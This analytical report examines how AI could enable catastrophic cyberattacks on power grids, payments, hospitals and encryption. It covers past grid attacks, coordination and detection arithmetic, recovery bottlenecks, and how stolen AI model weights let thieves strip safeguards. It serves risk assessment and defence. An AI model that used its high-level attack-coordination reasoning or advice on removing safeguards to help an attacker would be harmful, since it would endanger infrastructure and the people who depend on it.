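The need for computing power limits the worms and agents that have to run a large model. In the network that Guan and colleagues built, only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a suitable graphics processor. Copies on the other machines had to send their requests to an infected machine that could run the model. Defenders who find and disconnect those few machines could leave many other copies unable to plan new attacks.

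Attackers can avoid the shortage by using a commercial AI service, but the provider can close their account. Some steal other people's accounts. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a campaign, found by Amazon's security researchers, in which attackers used stolen access keys for AI models to search for more keys. To stop a campaign like that, providers would have to cancel stolen keys faster than the attackers' AI agents found new ones.

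Healey believes that attackers have had the advantage across the internet as a whole for decades, but that defenders can reverse this by also taking single actions that protect many systems. Windows Update, for example, delivers a patch to a huge number of machines without relying on each owner to act. Similarly, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses once depended on 13 central servers but had about 600 by 2021, making it much harder for an attacker to disable them all.

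CrowdStrike's security product could protect many organisations with a single update, which is also why one faulty update did so much damage. Suppliers can reduce this danger by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed and the company could have stopped the release. Waiting an hour between stages adds little risk when a worm needs days to spread, but with one as fast as Slammer, it would leave nearly every machine unprotected until the outbreak was over.

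## What it would take to cause a catastrophic blackout

To harm a whole country, even an attacker who has broken into the computers of hundreds of companies usually has to make physical equipment fail and keep it from working until people run short of something they need. Electricity is a good test case because water pumps, phones, card payments and freezers all depend on it, and attackers have cut it off before.

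### How a grid keeps its balance

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as people use at every moment. Any imbalance changes the frequency of the current, which is normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If a large power station stops, the other generators slow down under the extra load and the frequency falls. Operators keep spare capacity ready to correct this. If the frequency still falls too far, automatic devices cut power to some neighbourhoods to prevent a wider blackout.

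Other devices, called protective relays, disconnect a line or a machine before it overheats or breaks. They prevent damage, but they can also spread a failure. Suppose four lines bring 700 megawatts each into a region, and each can carry 1,000. If one line fails, the other three can handle the load at 933 each. If two fail, the remaining two would have to carry 1,400 each, so the relays disconnect them too and the region loses power. The power then takes other routes, which may overload in turn. In August 2003, without any attack on the grid, a cascade that began with a few lines in Ohio left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power.

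Most of those people had power again within two days, because the relays had disconnected the equipment before it broke. Replacing broken equipment takes far longer. A large high-voltage transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build it to order for one site, which takes many months and sometimes years. Utilities keep few spares. The length of a blackout depends mainly on whether equipment is disconnected or destroyed.

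### Attacks on real grids

The first confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack happened in western Ukraine on 23 December 2015. The attackers disrupted substations belonging to three regional companies at the same time, and up to 225,000 customers lost power for about three hours (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*). The attackers also tried to wipe the control-room computers to slow the repair. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand.

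A year later, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The attackers' program also tried to disable protective relays, which could have let equipment break when crews restored the power. The attempt failed because of programming mistakes. If it had worked, the blackout might have lasted much longer.

More recent attacks have damaged or stopped equipment without causing a large blackout. In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at Polish energy sites, but the power stayed on, according to *AI Vs Nation*, a blog post about a warning from the US agency CISA. In July 2026, an attack took a British power plant offline for four days, around the time of a coordinated attack on more than 30 American water utilities, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. The British government confirmed an incident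 at a "small-scale energy generator" but said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to Channel Insider's *UK Power Plant Outage Puts Cyber Governance in Focus*. Losing a small generator has little effect on a grid that can survive the sudden loss of its largest power station.

### One hundred million people for a week

In July 2026, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which examines a much larger attack, one that costs the United States $100 billion. That is Saeri and colleagues' threshold for a catastrophic loss, and about half the threshold in OpenAI's definition. Van der Merwe estimates that the attacker would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. This is 700 million person-days, at about $143 each.

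The 2003 blackout provides a rough check on that price. Officials estimated that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. If 50 million people lost power for an average of one day, each person-day without power cost $80 to $200. Prices have risen since then, but $143 per person-day is at least plausible.

GovAI describes its scenario as four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine supports this. That attack cut power to 225,000 customers (metered connections, usually households or businesses) for three hours, or about 28,000 customer-days. If each customer served 2.5 people, that is about 70,000 person-days, and the scenario's 700 million person-days is 10,000 times as many. Counting each customer as one person would raise the ratio to 25,000, which is still about four orders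 of magnitude.

The scenario is only 14 times as large as the 2003 blackout, which no attacker caused. A cascading failure like that one can cut power to half the people in the scenario, but only for about a day of the week. The attacker would have to find some way to keep the power off for the rest of the week.

### Why coordination is the hard part

GovAI examined two ways to cause a catastrophic blackout. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading failure and then keep operators from restoring the grid. The study found no single technical step in either case that only a few people in the world could manage. The main obstacle was combining many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

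Attacking many power companies takes a lot of work because they use control equipment of different makes and ages, so an attacker who has learned one company's systems has to start again at the next. The attacker also has to stay hidden in every company's systems until all of them are ready to be attacked. Suppose the plan needs access to 100 sites, and staff at each site have a 2% chance per week of finding the intruder. If one discovery alerts all the other sites, the chance of staying hidden at all 100 for ten weeks is 0.98^1,000, or less than two in a billion. If the weekly chance of discovery at each site is 0.1% instead, the chance of staying hidden rises to 37%.

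The assumption that one discovery alerts everyone is optimistic. If companies do not warn each other, an attacker who is discovered at ten of 100 sites still has access to the other 90. The Council on Foreign Relations described efforts to share warnings across the American power industry as in their infancy, and thought that security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker. That assessment is several years old.

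A few targets may also matter far more than the rest. A US federal analysis made public in 2014 suggested that losing nine critical substations on a hot day could black out most of the country. But that analysis was about physical sabotage, and a cyberattack would have to disable the nine substations just as thoroughly to have the same effect.

GovAI found attacks that cause $10 billion in damage "qualitatively easier". At the same cost per person-day, such an attack would require 70 million person-days without power, for example 35 million people for two days. A cascade slightly worse than the one in 2003 would be enough, even if the attacker destroyed nothing and did not interfere with repairs.

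### Whether AI agents could do the coordinating

AI agents could supply much of the labour that such an attack needs. In the PaperCut campaign, hundreds of agents broke into 395 organisations in two days, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents could also reduce the risk of discovery by shortening the preparation. If the intrusion at each of the 100 sites had a 2% chance of being discovered each week, the chance of all of them remaining undetected would be almost zero over ten weeks, 13% over one week and 75% over one day.

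But the PaperCut agents used the same exploit on every victim, which would not work on a grid with many kinds of equipment. The best published result on a simulated industrial control system is three successes in ten runs, on AISI's Cooling Tower, which nobody was defending. At that rate, an attacker who needed to succeed at 50 sites would have to try about 170, and each of the roughly 120 failures could alert defenders. Newer models would probably do better.

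Agents also have less opportunity to practise attacking a grid. An agent that writes an exploit for a printer program can test it repeatedly on a copy. It can study a computer model of a grid, but it cannot check how the real one would respond without revealing the attack. Keeping the power off for a week is harder still, because thousands of engineers would be working against the attacker, many of them on site with the equipment.

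AI agents are therefore likely to help most with breaking in and least with prolonging the blackout. More people would then be able to carry out a $10 billion attack well before a $100 billion one. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry. One reason he gives is that it makes no sense to "burn the resources of the ultimate offense on everything". If agents' help with breaking in made those resources easy to replace, an attacker would have less reason to save them.

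### When one supplier connects many sites

An attacker would need less coordination if many sites ran on equipment from one manufacturer. On 26 August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over this danger in *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026). The order lets the government ban foreign equipment, such as transformers, generators and batteries, that it considers a security risk. The government can also require companies to isolate or remove equipment they already have.

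According to The Insider's *Трамп объявил чрезвычайное положение из-за угроз, которые якобы создает иностранное оборудование энергосистеме*, the White House fears that manufacturers could leave hidden means of remote access in foreign grid equipment. In 2025 specialists found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels into current for the grid. The emergency order does not cover ordinary local distribution networks. The US government's audit office, the GAO, had warned in *Electricity Grid Cybersecurity* (2021) that those networks were increasingly at risk from cyberattacks.

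The spread of small solar plants and batteries can make a catastrophic blackout harder or easier to cause. Stockton (2025) points out in *Surfing the Wave* that it multiplies the targets an attacker has to disrupt, but does not think this solves the problem. The security firm Gridlock modelled an attack on Britain's grid batteries and found that compromising about 400 units, 29% of national capacity, could black out the entire country, home to 67 million people, according to Batteries International. This would be as hard as any other attack on hundreds of targets if the units all had different software, but a single breach might be enough if they took updates from one company.

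### Why the estimates differ

Gridlock puts the damage from such an attack at £2 billion to £10 billion, or up to about $13.5 billion, even though about two-thirds as many people lose power as in GovAI's scenario. At $143 per person-day, that damage corresponds to an outage of seven to 34 hours. Most of the difference between the two damage estimates could therefore come from how long the blackout lasts.

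*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a more expensive attack, in which malware disables generators in the north-eastern United States and cuts power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. Insurance Journal gives the total cost as $243 billion, rising to over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion of that. In the scenario, people also die as health and safety systems fail, and water runs short as electric pumps stop.

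The least costly version of Lloyd's scenario involves 50 of almost 700 generators and a blackout of about four days, according to Fortune (2015). Its total losses work out at $653 per person-day, more than four times GovAI's figure. The main reason may be that Lloyd's included effects on the wider economy over five years. In the middle version, these effects raised the total from $130 billion in direct losses to businesses and households to $544 billion. If the proportion is the same in the least costly version, its direct losses are about $58 billion, or $156 per person-day, which is close to GovAI's figure.

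In the trillion-dollar scenario, twice as many generators are damaged. If that blackout also lasted four days, as Fortune reports, it would cost about $2,700 a day for each person without power, more than ten times what an average American produces in a day. The trillion-dollar total makes sense only if it includes much longer outages in some places or years of lost growth.

Lloyd's also assumed away much of the difficulty of coordinating the attack. In its scenario, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, the attack succeeds even if the software disables only a tenth of the generators it targets. But the software has to disable 50 generators at about the same time, and specialists disagree about whether that is feasible. In a US government test in 2007, researchers wrecked a generator with commands sent over a network, but they had switched off its protective equipment first.

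A third approach starts from what attackers are likely to try. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, two of them on infrastructure. Each model multiplies four quantities:

- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each makes in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a success

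They estimated these first without AI and then with AI of a given skill, as measured by standard hacking tests.

In the small-infrastructure model, a capable nation-state attacks a regional utility with about 500,000 customers, and tens of thousands of them lose power for hours or days. In the large-infrastructure model, about a million customers of a utility serving several states lose power. The attacker in this second model wants to cause billions of dollars in losses, but not so much damage that the victim is certain to retaliate. Using GovAI's estimate of the cost per person and assuming 2.5 people per customer, the outage would have to last more than five days to cost $2 billion.

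| Scenario | Outage | Damage | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers, 3 hours | no agreed figure | Disrupt three regional companies |
| Murray and colleagues, small | Tens of thousands of customers, hours to days | economic costs to one region | Disrupt part of one utility |
| Murray and colleagues, large | About 1 million customers | billions of dollars | Disrupt part of one very large utility |
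| Gridlock, Britain | 67 million people | £2–10 billion | Compromise about 400 batteries |
| GovAI | 100 million people, a week | $100 billion | Coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets |
| Lloyd's | 93 million people, about 4 days | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | Disable 50 to 100 generators |

Murray and colleagues found that AI at the level of autumn 2025 already raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. A recurring explanation for the estimates for large utilities was that AI at the time could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but a model that solved the hardest test problems probably could. OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits suggest that AI has since reached roughly that level. With such a model, more attackers would target large utilities, but the number of successful attacks would grow less there than at small utilities.

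These results are tentative. Nine human experts worked on the ransomware model, but a language model simulating five experts produced the figures for AI's effect on infrastructure attacks. For ransomware, the human experts expected AI to increase the risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

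### The attack on French freezers

In October 2026, attackers caused physical damage at hundreds of sites in one night, without touching the grid. Late on 11 October, they began changing the settings of refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets. They lengthened the defrost cycle from one hour to eight, which heated the freezers and delayed the alarms. The attack reached more than 700 stores, about 7% of France's supermarkets, and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, recorded at least 15 fires, according to Báo Mới. The attackers also reached equipment at some small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

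The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* describes a store in Normandy where the manager found freezers at 40 degrees. The equipment was working again later that day, but the store threw away €3,000 worth of food and needed nearly a week to restock. Other stores lost more, but even if 700 stores each lost ten times that amount, the food would be worth about €21 million. The attack was far below every financial threshold for a catastrophe, because most stores in France were unaffected and nobody had to go without food.

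The attackers apparently needed little skill. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told the French Senate that they had not used the published flaws, and blamed weak passwords and controllers connected directly to the internet. Many of the controllers were old models that no longer received updates, so patching faster would not have helped. Strubel's account differs from one given on the first day, when a person close to the prime minister blamed a vulnerability in a Danish company's software, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

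AI's role in the attack is still unconfirmed, so the attack is better evidence of how exposed the equipment was than of what AI can do. It does show that an attacker can coordinate hundreds of physical effects when the targets share a product and a weakness. Stores in at least nine European countries reported similar incidents in November, according to Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets*. Attackers also targeted refrigerators at three sites of France's national blood service, where spoiled stock would be much harder to replace than frozen food.

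### Safeguards that do not need software

One store in south-western France had a sprinkler that the attackers could not switch off, and the heat triggered it when the cold room reached 50 degrees. A delivery driver found the flooded storage area at four in the morning, about five hours after the attack had probably begun, according to Antena 3's *Cum au fost atacate sute de frigidere din magazinele din Franța*. The sprinkler was designed to put out fires and did not protect the food. A simple heat-sensitive switch that cut power to the defrost heater at a few degrees above zero would have acted hours earlier, whatever the controller's software did.

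Power stations have similar devices. A spring holds a boiler's relief valve shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open. On many steam turbines, a weight on the shaft moves outwards if the turbine spins too fast, which shuts off the steam. An attacker who controls every computer in the building cannot change the strength of the spring or the mass of the weight. These devices protect a machine by stopping it, so they do not prevent a blackout. But a machine that has stopped safely can run again the next day, so the devices make it much harder for an attacker to keep the power off by destroying equipment.

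Manual control helps against an attacker who tries to obstruct the repair. Ukraine's crews could restore power in hours because the substations still had switches that worked by hand and the companies had enough people to operate them. Suppose an attack switches off 300 substations, and a crew needs two hours for each, including the drive. Sixty crews would finish in ten hours, but ten crews would need two and a half days. A company that has replaced most of its field staff with remote control may have too few crews to restore power quickly, even if its switches still work by hand.

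Some newer equipment lacks both kinds of protection. The digital relays that have replaced many mechanical ones are more precise, but an attacker may be able to change their settings. Batteries and solar inverters rely on software for almost everything they do. Local control can still help if it keeps working without a connection. In 2022, an attack on a satellite network cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, but the turbines kept producing power because each could run by itself.

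### Who would carry out such an attack

The states most capable of attacking a grid also have the most to lose from retaliation. GovAI thinks that some of them may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but that the risk of retaliation or escalation considerably deters them outside open conflict. If so, it is unclear whether better AI would make them more likely to attack. China's conduct fits this view. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* reports strong evidence that China has gained access to American energy systems, but China has not caused outages there. China could also be saving that access for a war.

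Deterrence is weaker when the attacker does not fear the victim. In January 2026, the US military's Cyber Command reportedly turned the power off and on in Venezuela to support the capture of President Nicolás Maduro, according to CSIS. Deterrence also does little to prevent small attacks. France took four weeks to blame Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the refrigeration attack. It then summoned the ambassador and warned of further sanctions, according to iefimerida's *Οι χάκερς που προκάλεσαν χάος στην Ευρώπη με επιθέσεις σε ψυγεία* (2026). Iran consistently denies carrying out malicious cyberattacks. A state that expects only this kind of response has little reason to stop, and the large-infrastructure attacker described by Murray and colleagues also plans on facing nothing stronger.

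Terrorists and other small groups may not fear retaliation, especially if nobody can find them, but they currently lack the people and skills to attack dozens of power companies. The Center for AI Safety argues that an AI able to carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure by itself could be "a new superweapon", comparable to nuclear weapons in the harm it threatens and possibly easier to acquire.

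GovAI replies, in effect, that an AI which let low-skilled attackers cause a $100 billion blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. It concludes that this scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed only at the grid, and that a $10 billion attack may be a more useful one. This is a sensible argument about what AI companies should test for, but a power company can take no reassurance from it, because the grid would still be exposed if such an AI became available.

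How much AI adds to the risk of a catastrophic blackout depends largely on who gains the ability to cause one. Suppose five states already can, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, for a total risk of about 0.5% a year. If AI made those states twice as skilled but no more willing, the risk would hardly change. If AI gave the same ability to 1,000 small groups, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of using it each year, they would add about 9.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. These numbers are invented, and the chance for small groups is especially hard to estimate because no such group has ever had the ability.

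## What can be restored after a breach and what cannot

The harm from an attack depends heavily on how quickly the victims recover. An outage is mostly an inconvenience if it ends before reserves run out. Hospitals keep fuel for their generators, pharmacies keep medicine, households keep some food and cash, and staff can work double shifts for a few days.

Suppose an attack stops every card and bank payment in a country of 20 million households. Two million of them can manage for two days before they run short of something they need, ten million for a week, and eight million for three weeks. If payments return within two days, nobody runs short. An outage of one week causes 10 million household-days of shortage, and an outage of two weeks causes 94 million. The second week adds more than eight times as much shortage as the first, so cutting the repair time from two weeks to one would prevent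 almost 90% of the shortage, as would giving every household another week of reserves.

### The steps of a recovery

Suppose an intruder has broken into a single bank that handles a million payments a day. Recovery takes five steps:

1. Staff detect the intruder and work out when the break-in happened and which machines it affected.
2. They isolate those machines. Disconnecting the payment system keeps the intruder from sending false payments, but it also stops the real ones.
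3. They work by hand. If 500 employees can each process 100 payments a day, the bank handles 5% of its normal volume and has to choose which payments matter most, such as wages.
4. They erase the affected machines and rebuild them from clean copies, starting with the login system that everything else needs.
5. They check that the account records are right before customers rely on them again.

Late detection makes recovery harder, because a backup made after the break-in may contain the intruder's tools. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) cites IBM's finding that financial companies took more than half a year on average to identify a breach. In POWER magazine, Leo Simonovich of the equipment maker Siemens Energy describes the problem for critical infrastructure as "minutes to exploit, months to recover", and recommends routinely saving copies of systems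 known to be safe. Such copies help most with software, because a bank can run last year's payment program for a while but cannot use last year's account balances.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November 2026 gives some evidence of how long recovery takes without an attacker. Within a week, faults disrupted Microsoft's email and office services, American air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Marriott hotel group and an internal network of the National Security Agency. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told the Los Angeles Times, in *'It's not fine'* (2026), that a common cause seemed very unlikely but nobody could rule it out.

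The air traffic failure is the best documented. On 13 November a contractor was installing a router at a communications site in Arkansas, unaware of a defect in the main fibre-optic line. The installation flooded a backup copper line with traffic, which made older equipment unstable at 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* reports that enough radio and radar kept working for about 3,500 aircraft already in the air to land safely.

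Engineers stabilised the network in less than five hours, but the airlines needed days to recover. They cancelled 12,462 flights on the 13th, some for other reasons, and more than 18,000 in total over three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Nearly a third of the cancellations therefore came on the two days after the network was working again. Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026) explains that aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities, and that federal limits on working hours kept many crews from flying late into the night.

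The other recoveries were also fairly quick. JPMorgan's transactions were back to normal by about 6.30 pm the same day, and Microsoft restored its services within two or three days, according to IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages*. But conditions were favourable, because each organisation had mainly its own systems to repair, its data were intact, and nobody was working against the repair crews. The FAA could also resume flights long before its head gave Congress a detailed explanation on 1 December, but after an attack, engineers who don't know how the intruder got in can't be sure it is safe to reconnect.

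Patching quickly can itself cause outages. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" as expected when they were patched after the PHP alert in October. The Bank of England warned in July that AI might force financial companies to update their software more often and so raise the risk of disruption, according to Eastern Eye's *Bank of England warns AI is making the financial system more vulnerable*. An organisation that patches within hours needs a quick way to return to the old version.

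### Many victims, few experts

Recovery takes longer when many organisations need the same specialists. Suppose a country has 40 teams that can rebuild a wrecked network, and each needs five days per victim. If an attack hits 40 organisations, all of them are working again after five days, and the total outage is 200 organisation-days. If it hits 400, the teams need ten rounds, the last victims wait 50 days, and the total outage is 11,000 organisation-days, which is 55 times as much for ten times as many victims.

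The order of repair matters a great deal. If 80 of the 400 victims are hospitals and the teams start with them, the average hospital is working again after 7.5 days, compared with 27.5 days if the teams go in random order. But someone needs the authority to set the order. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber points out that the cybersecurity agency CISA coordinates the American response to a major attack but has no clear power to direct other agencies. He also recommends an operations centre where officials can meet in person, because an attack on several sectors might disrupt their communications.

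Help from outside may also run out. After a natural disaster in one part of the United States, crews and supplies arrive from other parts of the country. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) warns that simultaneous crises in many regions would leave less help for each, and recommends local stocks of medicine, fuel, food and water. AI could shorten the wait for specialists by doing part of their work. At Hugging Face, AI agents reconstructed the July attack in hours instead of days, although staff still had to rebuild the servers.

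### When a large bank cannot pay

In banking, an outage at one organisation can quickly affect the others. Eisenbach and colleagues studied Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. It carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day in 2018, and the five most active banks sent close to half of that.

In their main scenario, an attack leaves one of those five banks unable to send payments for a day. It can still receive them, because Fedwire credits its account whether or not its own computers work. Suppose another bank starts the day with $12 billion, pays the attacked bank $9 billion and expects $10 billion back. It would normally end the day with $13 billion, but it ends with $3 billion because the other $10 billion is stuck in the attacked bank's account.

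The researchers repeated this calculation with the actual payments from each day in 2018. They counted a bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fell far enough below its own past average. On average, the attack impaired 6% of the other banks, but these held 38% of the other banks' assets. *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the journal version of the study, put that share of assets at 31%.

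If the attacked bank sends no payments for five days, the impaired share rises to almost 60%. To return to their thresholds, the impaired banks would need $122 billion on day one and $1 trillion on day five, which is more than a fifth of the Federal Reserve's total assets at the time.

Banks may also react by holding on to their money. When the researchers let banks stop paying once their own deficits became unusually large, the number of impaired banks hardly changed, but the value of missing payments exceeded 2.5 times the country's daily output. Most of these payments were between financial institutions, and many could go through later, so the figure does not measure lost production.

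An attacker could start such a chain without breaking into a giant bank. In another scenario, an attack on a service provider shared by several large and medium-sized banks impaired 60% of the system, again measured by assets, in one day. On 23 of the 250 days in the data, a well-chosen group of small American banks could have impaired one of the five largest banks. On those days, the smallest group that could have done so had 24 banks on average.

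JPMorgan's bug had much milder effects than the modelled attack because it delayed payments without stopping them. The bank called it "not a systemic issue" in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*, and other banks noticed only slower transactions with JPMorgan. The study also leaves out any rescue, although the Federal Reserve could lend the other banks what they were missing until the attacked bank recovered, and $122 billion is a manageable sum for a central bank. An outage at one bank would therefore probably fall well short of catastrophe, provided the central bank's own systems worked and people believed their money was safe.

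### Larger estimates and the central banks' view

Lloyd's (2023) modelled a worse case, in which an attack on a major payments system disrupts business around the world. The global economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. The American losses alone would exceed OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm. But the global total is less than 1% of what the world produces in five years.

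The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack*. Lloyd's could have given the $16 trillion version a weight of at most about 9%, and only if the middle version cost no more than the mildest. The weights apply only once the attack has succeeded, so they do not measure how likely such an attack is.

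Central banks now treat AI as part of this risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says more capable AI agents and freely downloadable models are making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". They also tie financial companies more closely together, because many depend on the same technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that in a survey by the Bank and another regulator, 88% of responding companies expected AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high effect on their risks within two years.

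That survey measures worry and does not predict losses. The Bank's planned exercises should provide better evidence about recovery. Its 2027 stress test will include a frontier AI scenario and examine how companies restore their services. In December 2026 the financial authorities are due to practise coordinating their response to several incidents at once. The New York study covers attacks on several banks but not how the authorities would respond.

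### Corrupted records

The banks in these scenarios eventually get their systems back and know who owns what. If an attacker has changed the records, neither working computers nor a loan from the central bank will correct them.

Suppose the bank with a million payments a day copies its records every night. If an attack wipes its computers at noon, staff load last night's copy and add the morning's payments from a separate log. If the attacker instead makes small changes to some customers' balances every night for 60 days before anyone notices, all the recent copies contain false balances, and the last clean copy is 60 days old. The bank then has to reprocess 60 million payments to bring that copy up to date, using a log that the attacker may also have changed.

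Records held by others can help restore the correct balances. Many payments involve a second bank, which keeps its own copy, and customers have statements and payslips. But comparing them all takes time, and some customers will dispute the results, honestly or not. People will also have acted on the false balances in the meantime. Some may have missed a mortgage payment because their account appeared empty, and others may have spent money they didn't have.

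Eisenbach and colleagues expected that rebuilding a large bank's records would be an "unprecedented" task, and that legal uncertainty could prolong it. In 2021 Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, worried that an attack which left financial companies unable to track payments could set off a market collapse. Fear could spread the damage beyond the bank that was attacked. Customers can't withdraw money from a bank whose systems are down, but they can withdraw it from others that might have the same problem. The authorities could close all banks for a few days to prevent this, but households would then have to live on the cash they had.

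Banks can prevent much of this by checking their records early and often. A bank that compares its records with those of other banks every day might end up with one day of false entries instead of 60. Staff could also replay the payments with confidence from a log whose entries can be added but never changed. Quietly changing records is also harder than wiping them, because the changes have to pass every check until the old copies are out of date. AI could help attackers invent plausible entries and help banks spot them, and there is little public evidence on which effect is larger.

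### Deaths in hospitals

When a hospital loses its computers, staff go back to paper, laboratory results arrive late and ambulances go elsewhere. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, measured the effect on patients by combining a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals with the payment records of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

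The number of patients treated at hospitals fell by 17% to 25% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks. To measure deaths, the researchers looked at patients already in hospital when an attack began, because a hospital that turns ambulances away may end up with an unusual mix of new patients. Normally about three in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients die in hospital, and during an attack about four did. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

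Even the upper estimate, which covers six years and many attacks, is small compared with most thresholds for a catastrophe, but it leaves out younger patients and anyone who died because an ambulance had to drive further. A simultaneous attack would be much worse. If a country had 80,000 people in hospital, half of them elderly, and an attack disabled every hospital at once, one extra death per 100 elderly patients would mean 400 deaths. The true number would probably be higher, because ambulances would have no unaffected hospitals nearby to go to. A toll of 400 would be several times California's threshold of 50 people but below OpenAI's threshold of thousands.

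Backup power and paper procedures save lives only if they are ready when the attack starts.

### Secrets that stay stolen

A bank can replace a stolen card number and a company can change a stolen password, but nobody can change a patient's medical history or issue new fingerprints. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million.

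It can also be hard to find out what was taken. In November 2026 an intruder breached an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available information. A person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that the problem had been resolved, but it was unclear what the intruder had learned. The total harm is hard to estimate because it depends on what someone later does with the stolen secrets. A stolen list of informants could lead to dozens of deaths, and a stolen military plan could affect the outcome of a war. But plans change, and many secrets lose their value within a few years.

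The *weights* of an AI model are the numbers that store what it has learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If a thief copies them, the developer can't cut off the thief's access, monitor what the model does or withdraw it from use. In 2023, Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions this case and notes that small teams with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards.

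A thief who took the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore use the model without its safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in its tests. The theft would give people a dangerous ability that the developer had refused them, though it would not directly harm a society. If the thief posted the weights online, thousands of others could use them too.

How much the theft of a model matters depends on how long that model stays ahead of those people can download legally. If freely available models reach a similar level during 2027, as Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects, a theft in December 2026 would bring the danger forward by a year at most. Defenders would have up to a year less for patching, and neither an arrest nor a payment could restore that time.

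### Messages recorded today and read later

A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them years later if someone finds a way to break the cipher. Changing the cipher then would protect new messages but not those already recorded.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the number of years until its senders switch to a safer cipher, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old one. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too early. Suppose medical records must stay secret for 20 years, hospitals switch in five years, and the old cipher fails in 12. A record sent today becomes readable eight years too early, and one sent just before the switch 13 years too early. Switching after one year instead of five would protect four years of messages, but not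 those already recorded.

AI may be making *z* smaller. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that a Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, the basis of the new ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result is a faster attack on some lattice problems, though running it would require a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack does not break the new US standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advises organisations to continue switching to the new ciphers. On 3 December NIST, which sets those standards, said it remained confident in them.

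The more worrying findings, which concern ciphers in use today, remain unpublished. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that these findings led US officials to urge a faster switch, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Outsiders can't judge from these statements how serious the weaknesses are.

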